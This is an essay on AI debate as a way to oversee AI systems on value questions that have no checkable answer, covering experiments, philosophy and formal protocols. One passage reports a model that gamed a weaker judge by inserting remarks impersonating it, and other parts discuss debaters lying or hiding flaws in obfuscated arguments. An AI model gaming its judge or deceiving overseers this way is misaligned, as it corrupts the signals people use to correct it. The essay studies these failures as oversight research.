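# AI debate on questions of value, strategy and judgment that have no verifiable answer

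## How AI debate works, and what is missing when no answer can be checked

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a limit of training AI systems by human approval. Someone who can't program a robot to do a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one, so their ratings can train the robot. But ratings stop helping once the output is too complicated for the rater to assess. Another AI system could point out flaws in the output, but the rater may not be able to tell real flaws from invented ones, so someone would have to check the criticism too, and so on. Debate makes this repeated criticism a game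 in which the debaters challenge each other's arguments and try to win the judge's decision.

Researchers have tested debate mostly on questions whose answers they already knew. Ethical, policy and strategic questions have no answer key, and researchers disagree about whether people can use debate to supervise AI systems on these questions.

### The game

In its simplest form the game has five parts:

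1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict. The instruction might be to choose whichever debater said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Training works by self-play, the technique that produced superhuman Go programs. Copies of one model debate each other many times, and each verdict makes the model more likely to do what the winning copy did. Because human judges' time is expensive, a second model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, the model can skip the debate and give users the answer it would have opened with, so the verdicts matter mainly as a training signal. The debaters don't have to lie,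 because unlike lawyers they choose what to argue for.

AI debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies gives the opponent a chance to win by refuting the lie, so honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that at equilibrium, when neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim about lying as an empirical one that might hold for some questions and judges but not others.

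The main example in "AI safety via debate" is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end it, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali at first, then sure it was the wrong choice after hearing about the passport.

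A full comparison of Alaska and Bali would be a tree of arguments about beaches, summer temperatures and the rival merits of Hawaii, each with replies and replies to those replies. The judge sees only one branch, but it can stand for the whole tree because two opponents chose it, each looking for the strongest move at every turn. If there had been a better objection to Bali, Alice would have used it. For the same reason, a debater who changes course loses. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she has conceded that Bali beat her opening answer. A theorem about idealized judges gives this account some mathematical support.

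Irving and colleagues assume, though, that the judge can rank pairs of destinations. The debaters can settle how long a passport takes, but the judge supplies the view that warmth matters more than whatever Alaska has to offer. This assumption is harmless for a vacation, since the judge is the one travelling. It is a bigger assumption when the judge is ranking policies that other people will have to live under.

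### Consultancy, and results where the answer is known

To test whether a second debater adds anything, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, one expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions, and the experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues meant it as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which a model learns to sound right to someone who can't tell whether it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in roughly the same position as the judge. In the original experiment, people judged questions about stories they had not read, with human experts quoting from the text. The judges were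 right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Consultancy seems to work less well when the consultant is more skilled. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues that *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

More recent work finds that debate usually helps people modestly on questions with known answers, and that AI judges are less dependable. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), people assessed factual claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief.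 Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%, and consultancy produced no gain. Among AI judges with no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was just short of statistical significance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which used programming and logic problems, debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The one strong result for debate as a training method comes from Google DeepMind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from about 73% to 75%, closing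 about 45% of the gap to training on the correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues could measure that gain because they had the ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of any debate. They kept it out of the debate training and used it only to monitor the results. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. It had learned tricks such as inserting remarks that impersonated the judge. With a critic whose length was not limited, the critiques grew long, the critic won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Training stabilized after the team limited critiques to 150 words or fewer.

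Another team trying this on policy questions would see only the judge's verdicts, and in the run without a critic, those verdicts kept looking better as the answers got worse. The team might never learn that it had a problem, and it would have no good way to choose when to stop training.

### Four ways an answer can fail to be checkable

In a shorter account with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton divide tasks into "crisp" ones, which a program can grade, and "fuzzy" ones, such as writing quality, matters of taste and open-ended research. "Fuzzy" covers at least four situations, each of which poses a different difficulty for debate.

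Some questions have an answer that nobody can check yet, or that is impractical to check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent either did or did not compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one, but even an expert would struggle to tell which from the finished paper. Debate is for cases like this, since a critic who finds the discarded analyses can point the judge to them. Experimenters can also imitate such cases fairly well by hiding an answer they know from the judge.

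For other questions, the outcome arrives too late to use in training, and there may be only one. One of the sample questions in the 2018 proposal is whether to interview a job applicant called Eve. A firm that hires her learns something within a year or so, but a firm that turns her away never finds out how she would have done. Larger strategic questions are even harder to check. A government deciding whether to stockpile vaccine against a strain of flu that has not yet spread among people will see one outcome, perhaps decades later, and that outcome can make a sensible decision look foolish or a reckless one look wise.

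The answers to some questions depend on whose values are applied. Say a health service can afford either a drug that gives a few children decades of life or hip operations that spare many old people years of pain. Everyone might agree on the costs, the numbers and the medical effects and still disagree about what to buy. Replacing the judge may change the winning answer, without either judge having made a mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that researchers could study fuzzy tasks by using a more powerful AI judge as a proxy for ground truth. That seems reasonable for the social-science project, but for the health budget it would only measure agreement with one more judge's priorities.

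Finally, some questions may have no answer. Some philosophers think there is a true but unknown answer to how many hens would have to suffer for their suffering to outweigh one person's, and others think there is none. A debate that must end with a winner will produce one either way. Irving and colleagues address the similar case of a debater who doesn't know the answer. They want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. However, debate is useless if pleading ignorance always wins. Irving and colleagues concede that developers would notice if debaters constantly pleaded ignorance, but might not notice if a debater gave a confident answer when it should have pleaded ignorance.

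The answers to most real questions can be checked only in part. Whether to build a nuclear power station depends partly on cost estimates that an auditor could check, partly on accidents that may never happen, and partly on what people today owe to those who will inherit the waste. People who argue about whether debate works for such a question can easily be thinking of different parts of it.

Irving and colleagues played an informal version of debate in which two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who can't see it. Each debater may reveal a single pixel. Lying turned out to be extremely difficult, but they wrote that even if formal experiments confirmed this, "it is easy to be skeptical that debate works for complex moral questions". They worried that the judge might start from a mistaken moral sentiment and refuse to be argued out of it. To test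 this, they proposed picking a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias and checking whether two or three steps of debate changed the amount of bias. They listed experiments on value judgment as future work, with fairness and bias as likely subjects. The proposal is good, but somebody has to decide which answers are biased, so it works best where people already agree on that.

The doubt remains eight years later. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate carry over to domains without verifiable ground truth. They warn that in these domains an AI judge may find it much harder to tell flattering or merely plausible arguments from sound ones.

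There are four main positions on what to do about this. One holds that a good enough debate leads to a verdict close to what the judge would conclude after thinking carefully for far longer. Skeptics argue that the mathematical guarantees behind debate take the judge's basic judgments as given, and so do not apply to questions where those judgments are themselves in dispute. A more practical view is that AI systems should debate the facts on which a decision depends and leave the weighing of values to people. Others would use debates only to lay out the considerations for whoever has to decide, without a verdict.

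## The case that debate can stand in for careful reflection

A judge choosing between the children's drug and the hip operations has no answer key, but can still get the answer wrong by their own standards. They may have misread the survival figures, or a photograph of one of the children may have swayed them more than they would like. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) define the right answer as the one the judge would give after idealized reflection, if they knew everything relevant, could think for as long as they wanted, and had someone to point out their biases. They leave open whether anything is good in a more objective sense, since nobody can train an AI system on that kind of goodness yet. They also discuss mainly one person's values, because the problem is already hard for one person.

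Nobody can spend a thousand years thinking about a health budget, so the definition is useful only if something can substitute for that reflection. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a podcast interview, Irving describes debate as a way to compress the reflection into something a computer can run. A person with unlimited time would go through the whole tree of arguments about the drug and the operations, and the single branch that the debaters choose is meant to stand in for that tree. The debaters also have a reason to correct the judge's biases. If the photograph is helping the case for the drug, the debater arguing for hip operations will want to point that out. The other debater will want to keep using the photograph, so the argument assumes that exposing a bias usually works better than exploiting it.

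The judge doesn't have to list values in advance. In a 2018 talk, Askell gave the example of someone choosing between a road bike and a cheaper fixed-gear bike. One debater points out that the road bike is easier to ride on the local hills. If the buyer cares most about hills, the road bike is the better choice. The debate also reveals something about what the buyer wants, which may help with other questions.

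Irving thinks debate has an advantage here over amplification, an earlier proposal by Christiano in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and AI systems help answer them. People assessing a job applicant might break the decision into questions about education and experience, and never think to ask whether the applicant's name was influencing them. In a debate, a debater can raise that question even if they don't think of it themselves.

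This case depends on the belief that good reasoning can be explained. Irving doesn't expect any "magic in decision making", so a very wise person with a better answer should be able to explain it without asking the judge to take it on faith. That seems right for many questions, but some moral knowledge may not work this way. An experienced nurse may sense correctly that a patient isn't ready to hear bad news but be unable to say why. Irving sees a similar gap in factual questions, where debate has no good way yet to use a forecast of rain based on a feel for past weather. If much moral judgment is like the nurse's, debate will favour the answers that are easiest to argue for.

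### What the judge should aim at

A debate judge is usually told to reward the most useful true statement, but this instruction doesn't define "useful" for value questions. Idealized reflection could define it, but people have described such reflection in several ways, and each would require the judge to do something different.

Irving and Askell use the philosopher John Rawls's term, reflective equilibrium. Knight describes the method in *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person starts with moral judgments they made while well informed, calm and with nothing to gain, then looks for general principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment clash, they revise one or the other, until everything fits. In the "narrow" version, they only make the opinions they began with consistent. In the "wide" version, which Rawls preferred, they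 also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant knowledge from fields such as psychology and economics. Ideally they would consider every plausible principle, though Rawls doubted that anyone could.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in an article also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, give the example of Oona, who believes that hard work deserves a reward and that taxes should provide a good life for everyone. She also believes that the American economic system is unjust, but she sets this belief aside because it may come only from envy of the super-rich or from not understanding the system. She then compares two principles. The first is that society should maximize total well-being, which she notices could override what people have earned. The second, closer to Rawls's own, guarantees fair access to opportunities and lets people keep what they earn under rules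 that most benefit the worst off. She chooses the second and gives up part of her view on taxes to fit it. She now thinks taxes should pay for education and health care but don't have to guarantee everyone a good life.

Debaters could do much of this work for Oona. One would propose the well-being principle, the other would describe a case where it takes away what someone has earned, and either might bring up the envy. As the judge, she would pick the answer that best fits the principles and judgments she still holds after hearing the debate. Rawls's starting conditions would also exclude some judges, such as a man on the waiting list for a new hip when the debate is about hip operations.

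*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) asks what a superintelligent AI should do on behalf of all humanity. Its simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred really wants box B. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everyone: it is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together", to the extent that their wishes would then agree. A judge with this aim would have to work out what people in general would come to want, and could not rely on a conviction that most others would still reject after the same reflection.

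Yudkowsky also uses "distance" to measure how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would agree as soon as someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible. Debate can reach the short-distance wishes and perhaps some of the medium ones, but not the incomprehensible ones, because a judge living today has to find the winning argument convincing. This limit may be a good thing. Yudkowsky would let people's incomprehensible future selves warn against an action much more readily than recommend one.

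Christiano has tried to make the standard exact enough for a machine to use. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay on the website Arbital, he imagines spending a few days on a question Q. He can run experiments, talk to friends, and consult an oracle J that instantly answers any other question. Write R(Q, J) for the answer he ends up with. The oracle expresses his considered judgment if

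J(Q) = R(Q, J) for every question Q.

The oracle already gives the answers that Christiano would reach with its help, so more reflection changes nothing. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such oracle exists if its answers can be random. To find out whether white can win from a chess position, Christiano would ask the oracle about the position after each possible move. The oracle's answers match those he would reach by asking it about the moves after that, and so on until checkmate. A debate judge with this aim would try to give the verdict they would reach after days of work, with days of work also spent on every side question. The debate would cover only the side questions on which the debaters disagreed.

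Christiano has doubts about these definitions. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be no better than the child's first reaction, and adults may be in the same position on harder questions. He thinks adults have a better chance because they know to ask how they should approach a question. He also worries that an answer could work like a virus, making him repeat it whatever the question. An oracle that always gave this answer would satisfy the equation. *Humans Consulting HCH* describes a closely related model, in which a person consults a machine that perfectly imitates that person consulting the machine. Christiano considers it the best precise model of a person's enlightened judgment, but also "pretty problematic".

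Irving mentions reflective equilibrium and coherent extrapolated volition as two names for roughly the same thing, but they can lead to different decisions. Suppose a judge would always conclude, however long they reflected, that a year of a child's life matters ten times as much as a year of a pensioner's. This judge should probably choose the drug under Rawls's standard or Christiano's, but perhaps not under Yudkowsky's if most people would still disagree. Anyone running debates about public money would have to tell the judges which standard to use.

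### Identical résumés and experts who agree

Whichever standard the judges use, nobody can check a verdict against the result of idealized reflection. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving suggests two ways to test debate on value questions anyway, both using questions that the experimenters can at least partly answer.

The first test builds on an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés. Employers replied more often to résumés with white-sounding names than to otherwise identical ones with African American-sounding names. Irving and Askell would add a few steps of debate on whether to call the applicant back. Nobody knows whether a particular applicant deserves a call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Debate would fail the test if a debater could win by subtly using the name to make the judge afraid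 of the applicant.

A smaller gap between the names would be good evidence that debate can correct at least one moral bias. The test wouldn't assess the rest of the hiring decision, since a judge who called everybody back would get a perfect score. The judges would also know they were in an experiment, unlike the original employers, so they might try harder to be fair. The test works only for biases that the experimenters already recognize.

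For the second test, the experimenters find two experts who agree on the answer to a question in their field, which could be ethics. A coin flip decides which of them has to argue for something false, and a layperson judges. Irving and Askell report a few informal attempts in theoretical computer science. In one, the layperson misunderstood the question early on and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a later debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer could solve a famous type of logic puzzle. Nobody has proved the answer, so which answer counted as correct was partly a matter of expert opinion. Everyone who judged the debate identified the liar. Irving and Askell offer this as an illustration, not as data.

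A larger version of this test could show whether laypeople can follow an argument to the experts' conclusion while a skilled opponent tries to mislead them, but not whether the experts are right. For much of the twentieth century, doctors widely agreed that it was better not to tell patients they had cancer. If two of those doctors had debated the question, and the one assigned the supposedly false answer had convinced the judge that patients should be told, the experimenters would have recorded an error. The test also leaves out every question on which experts disagree, which is where people most need help. And honest debaters may win too easily, because most experts have little practice at lying about their subject, a handicap trained AI debaters wouldn't have.

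Irving and Askell also mention comparing judges' verdicts with those of people who had more time to think, though only as a way to pick out good judges. This seems to test the claim that debate approximates long reflection more directly than either of Irving's tests. For example, one group could judge a twenty-minute debate on the health budget while another spent a month reading and talking about it. It would be encouraging if the two groups tended to agree with each other but not with people who got neither the debate nor the month. Still, a month is far short of unlimited time, and the slower group could share the faster group's biases.

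### The threshold, and the option to wait

Debate could also make judges worse. In the 2018 talk, Askell proposed that there is a threshold of "rationality and goodness". A judge above it who learns that a decision was biased will want to fix it. This improves their next verdict, which teaches the debaters to point out biases, so the judge gets more help the next time. A judge below the threshold responds to appeals to their worst instincts, so the debaters learn to make those appeals, and the verdicts get worse. Askell called this speculative. Irving and Askell later described the threshold as "only intuition". They said there might instead be a wide middle range in which debate neither clearly helps nor clearly harms, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even very good judges fall below it on many of them. They didn't know whether most people are above or below it,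 and hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges".

Some later evidence is mildly encouraging. In the experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues, some of the misinformed people accepted correction. But the experimenters had only just planted those mistaken beliefs, which were about unfamiliar technology. People may be much less willing to give up a belief about abortion or immigration that they have held for thirty years. If the threshold varies by question, good results on factual questions don't show that the same judges are above it on moral ones.

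Irving and Askell don't need debate to settle every question. They expect people to go on disagreeing about some values even in reflective equilibrium. In such cases, they think an AI system should choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or hand the question back to people for more deliberation. If the decision could be catastrophic, the system should wait. Debate allows for this by letting a debater win by admitting ignorance. Yudkowsky included a similar safeguard. When people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, his AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts itself down.

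Waiting is not always safe. Irving and Askell give the example of a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve left or right. Irving believes the largest moral choices, such as what humanity should do with the long-term future, can safely wait, but he calls this "a very strong assumption about the world". The podcast's host, Lucas Perry, added that it holds only if people coordinate, since anyone who would rather not wait can go ahead alone. The assumption is more plausible for the far future than for most government decisions. If a health service spends a year putting off the choice between the drug and the operations, patients get neither that year. Inaction in such a case is itself a choice, which someone would have to defend like any other option.

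### Whether people would accept the result

A process that overrules people's moral views may be of little use if they won't accept the outcome. In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 Americans for a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion was immoral and about 45% strongly disagreed. Most of those who didn't consider it immoral said they would keep that view even if there were strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious. More than 80% of all respondents thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years.

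Survey respondents were much more flexible about procedures. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked them whether each of seven mechanisms leads to good social policy, including democracy, thinking for a long time, and debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree. On average, respondents agreed with all seven. They agreed more when asked to imagine the mechanisms in a future society whose members were kind, well educated and smarter than anyone alive today. They agreed less when asked to imagine a mechanism reaching the opposite of their own view, and less still when that view was about abortion. Even then, the average response stayed positive for every mechanism except asking friends and family.

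Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that an AI system aligned to a process such as debate might win wider support than one aligned to particular moral beliefs. They rightly call their evidence mild. The sample wasn't nationally representative, people tend to agree with survey statements, and no question mentioned AI. Respondents also expected most of the mechanisms to end up near their own opinions, which explains some of their support, though the correlations were all below 0.5. They gave up nothing by telling a researcher that wise people in the future may overrule them on abortion. They approved of a debate between well-intentioned experts, and might feel differently about one between two AI systems trained to win.

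### Whether there is an equilibrium to reach

A more fundamental objection is that people may not have a reflective equilibrium for debate to approximate. Irving and Askell raise it themselves, quoting the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. If Sugden is right, removing a person's errors may not leave a settled set of values. According to Knight, Rawls conceded that even one person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of the reflection could affect where it ended. Evidence can help show how often reflection converges and how much the order of the arguments matters.

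Irving and Askell don't expect human values to fit any philosophically consistent account, and they concede that reflective equilibrium may break down when applied to real people. But they argue that debate doesn't need this consistency. It still makes sense as a conversation when two debaters are trying to convince a judge who relies on intuition, rules of thumb and emotion. Where debate doesn't work, they say, the system can express uncertainty or do nothing. They also see this messiness as a reason to run experiments with real people instead of theorizing about ideal ones.

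This reply shows that debate can still produce verdicts. It doesn't show that the verdicts are right, because Irving and Askell defined the right answer as the one the judge would give in reflective equilibrium. Without that equilibrium they need a weaker claim, and elsewhere in the paper they suggest that it may be enough to know that one form of debate is reliably better than another. Something similar could hold for debate compared with no debate. A judge who stops marking down applicants for their names has improved, whether or not the improvement leads towards a final state. That kind of improvement may be enough for many uses, but it gives less reason to trust a verdict on a question where people can't already recognize an improvement.

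Irving also has reservations about reflective equilibrium where it does exist. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says he wouldn't trust it if it supported locking in people's current values for good, and would want the debate to conclude that the question was too dangerous to decide. That is sensible, but if reflective equilibrium defines the right answer, he has no grounds for rejecting this one. He seems to be relying on a separate conviction that people should keep their options open. A defender of reflective equilibrium could reply that any equilibrium has to fit a conviction this firm. However, Rawls treated even the firmest convictions as provisional, so a persuasive enough debater might argue the judge out of this one.

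## The case that the mathematical guarantees do not reach value questions

The 2018 proposal included a theorem supporting debate, and later papers proved stronger ones. The theorems describe how a weak judge can get a right answer from two powerful debaters. They assume that the question has a right answer and that the judge's basic judgments lead to it. A skeptic can therefore accept every proof and still deny that any of them applies to a question such as what a health service should buy.

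### Choosing a judge to fit the problem

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program H, which reads a question q and a debate and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. H has to be fast. Its running time can grow polynomially with the length n of the question, for example as n² or n³, but not exponentially, as 2ⁿ. The debaters can compute anything. If Alice argues for "yes" with one statement x, and Bob makes one reply y, then Alice wins with best play when

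∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

In words, there is some statement x such that H sides with Alice whatever Bob replies. With more turns the formula becomes

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

Longer debates appear to settle harder problems. Without debate, the judge H can settle only the problems it could solve alone. With one statement from Alice, it can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as a sudoku. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes astronomically long.

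For example, Alice might state how many primes there are below some hundred-digit number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 330 rounds they are arguing about a single number. H only has to check whether that number is prime.

Irving and colleagues start from a problem that already has a right answer, such as counting primes, and then choose a judge to fit it. With a value question, the judge is a particular person with particular opinions, and nobody has defined a problem for that person to fit. One could define the right answer as whatever the formula gives with this person as H. But the theorem would then be empty, because the right answer would be defined as the result of a perfectly played debate.

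Suppose a government is choosing between a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets (option A) and a scheme that gives helmets away and lets riders decide (option B). Two judges accept the same scores out of ten for each option on welfare and liberty, but they weight the two values differently. The first gives welfare a weight of 0.7 and liberty 0.3, and the second does the reverse.

| | Welfare | Liberty | First judge's total | Second judge's total |
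|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: helmet law | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| B: free helmets | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Debate could help either judge. If Bob persuaded the first judge that the law deserved only 5 for welfare, its total would drop to 4.4 and free helmets would win, so Alice has a strong reason to expose the lie. With good debaters, both debates are sound relative to the judge, which means that each judge reaches the verdict their own weights imply, whether or not those weights are right. But the two verdicts are still opposite, even with no lies left to expose. The verdict changes when the weight on welfare passes 0.6, and none of the theorems helps determine which side of 0.6 a judge's weight should be on.

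This objection holds even if there is a right weight. A judge whose weight is on the wrong side of 0.6 will still get the helmet question wrong, and better debaters will only make the error more consistent.

Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy, mainly because they don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also note that the theorem assumes judges are limited but make no errors. On a value question, it is hard even to say what would count as an error in the judge's basic judgments.

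### Human judgment as an oracle

The 2018 theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption for the honest debater, who can win with not much more effort than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The paper also represents human judgment explicitly, as an oracle O that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The task becomes a list of instructions M, some of which consult O. This oracle gives the answers people would give now, whereas the one in Christiano's definition gives considered judgments.

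In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, with instructions to leave out studies that have clear methodological flaws. She follows the instructions, writes down every step, and estimates that three-quarters of people would call a certain study flawed. If Bob disputes this estimate, human raters look at that one study, and nobody has to check the rest of the review. Alice wins if the share of raters who call the study flawed is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.

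Alice's estimate is therefore correct if it matches the raters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal analyses of this kind treat human judgments "as defining what is correct". This is convenient for the caffeine studies, but it is a simplification, because a statistician might be able to show that most of the raters were wrong. If the instruction were to leave out unfair policies, the same simplification would assume away the main difficulty.

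The proof makes three assumptions about the oracle and the instructions, and each is harder to accept for moral judgments.

The theorem models human judgment as an oracle with a fixed probability of answering yes to each question. But people's answers to moral questions can depend on the wording and on what they have just heard. One could treat every combination of wording and context as a separate question with its own fixed probability, but the model doesn't show which version is the right one to ask. The theorem also covers only questions on which following the instructions from start to finish would produce a yes more than two-thirds of the time or less than one-third of the time. If the result depends on whether a helmet law is unfair, and raters split 55 to 45, the theorem doesn't apply. Many contested value questions probably divide people about this evenly.

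The oracle's answers to repeated questions must also be independent. A person who hears the same question twice will remember their first answer, so developers would need a new rater each time. Using new raters is feasible, but it doesn't correct mistaken opinions that the raters share. Polling more of the doctors who believed in hiding a cancer diagnosis from patients would only have given a more precise estimate of their opinion.

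The third assumption, the Lipschitz condition, limits how much small changes in people's answers can affect the result. If the chance of a yes changes by at most ε on every question, the chance that the whole procedure ends in a yes can change by at most K × ε. K is 1 for instructions that ask one question and repeat the answer, but some moral rules have a much higher K. Suppose the instructions reject any policy that violates the rights of any of 100 groups. If the raters are certain that a policy violates nobody's rights, its chance of passing is 100%. If they become only 99% sure about each group, its chance of passing all 100 checks falls to about 37%. K for this rule is 100.

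A high K is expensive. When Bob disputes a step, the published protocol collects r human answers about it, where

d = 150K, rounded up, and r = 192 × d² × ln 100.

For K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million. For the rule about 100 groups, r would be about 199 billion. These constants are artefacts of the proof, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean, a proof-checking language, has different ones. But r grows with the square of K for an ordinary statistical reason: estimating a percentage ten times more precisely takes about a hundred times as many answers. The method's main achievement is that the number of answers doesn't grow with the length of the task.

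Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that the oracle is likely to be flawed in practice, and they ask whether debate could still work if the oracle answered some questions wrongly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that the people consulted make systematic errors and requires the whole procedure to give a safe result anyway. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked Irving how to decide what human error rate to assume. Developers could test raters on factual questions with known answers, but there are no known answers to most value questions.

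### Arguments that survive small mistakes

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out an argument that people could check in full, which is impractical for the hardest problems. She could instead split a claim into smaller claims and argue about only one of them, but this lets her hide a flaw. Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes and Alice says it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. A quick test tells both debaters that the number isn't prime, so at least one of her claims is false, but neither can work out which. Bob therefore can't win, even though he knows Alice is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

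*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob, the estimator, can win without finding the flaw in the argument made by Alice, the prover. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the process repeats until it reaches a question that human judgment can settle. If one of Alice's 100 subclaims is false and she doesn't know which, Bob can give each of them 99%. Whichever she picks, he is probably off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing.

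But Bob can also express slight doubts about every part of a good argument. An honest Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, for some small number ρ. For example, suppose Alice claims that most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is 4. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she tends to lose even when she is right. An honest Bob can still beat false arguments on average, so the method tends to err by rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones.

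In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol with stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small mistakes, in which case she loses, or pick one of her subclaims at random to examine. If she claims that two-thirds of papers support her when most do not, Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim. If she claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single bad paper could overturn her conclusion, so Bob can have the argument rejected. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, while the earlier one held only on average. With three layers of such arguments, Bob would catch a false claim in at least one debate in 64. Checking everything could require nearly a million checks.

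Throwing out sensitive arguments favours some moral views over others, though it seems sensible for research papers. Under the rule against violating anyone's rights, a debater needs only one example to argue that a policy is wrong. To argue that the policy is permissible, a debater has to show that it violates the rights of none of the 100 groups, and a single mistake would overturn that conclusion. The protocol would throw this argument out, so the debater would have to find a more stable one. A judge who believes in absolute rights would therefore tend to hear successful arguments against policies and few in their favour. A judge who adds up harms and benefits would have this problem much less often.

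Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that proof checkers can handle claims that need precise arguments, such as those in mathematics, leaving debate for claims that rest on a lot of imprecise evidence. An argument that a policy violates nobody's rights fits neither category, because it has to hold at every step, like a proof, but software can't settle what counts as a violation.

Li and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees at the start on a simple rule for getting from the subclaims to the conclusion. In their example, a claim is true if most correct papers support it. In the helmet example, the rule is the pair of weights, which the two judges disagree about.

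They also prove that their protocol is about as efficient as possible if debaters can use human judgment only by asking questions. They say a more efficient protocol might have to "read the code" that produces the judgment, which they think is implausible. People's reasons are the closest thing they have to such code, and moral debates are largely about reasons, but the proofs make no use of them.

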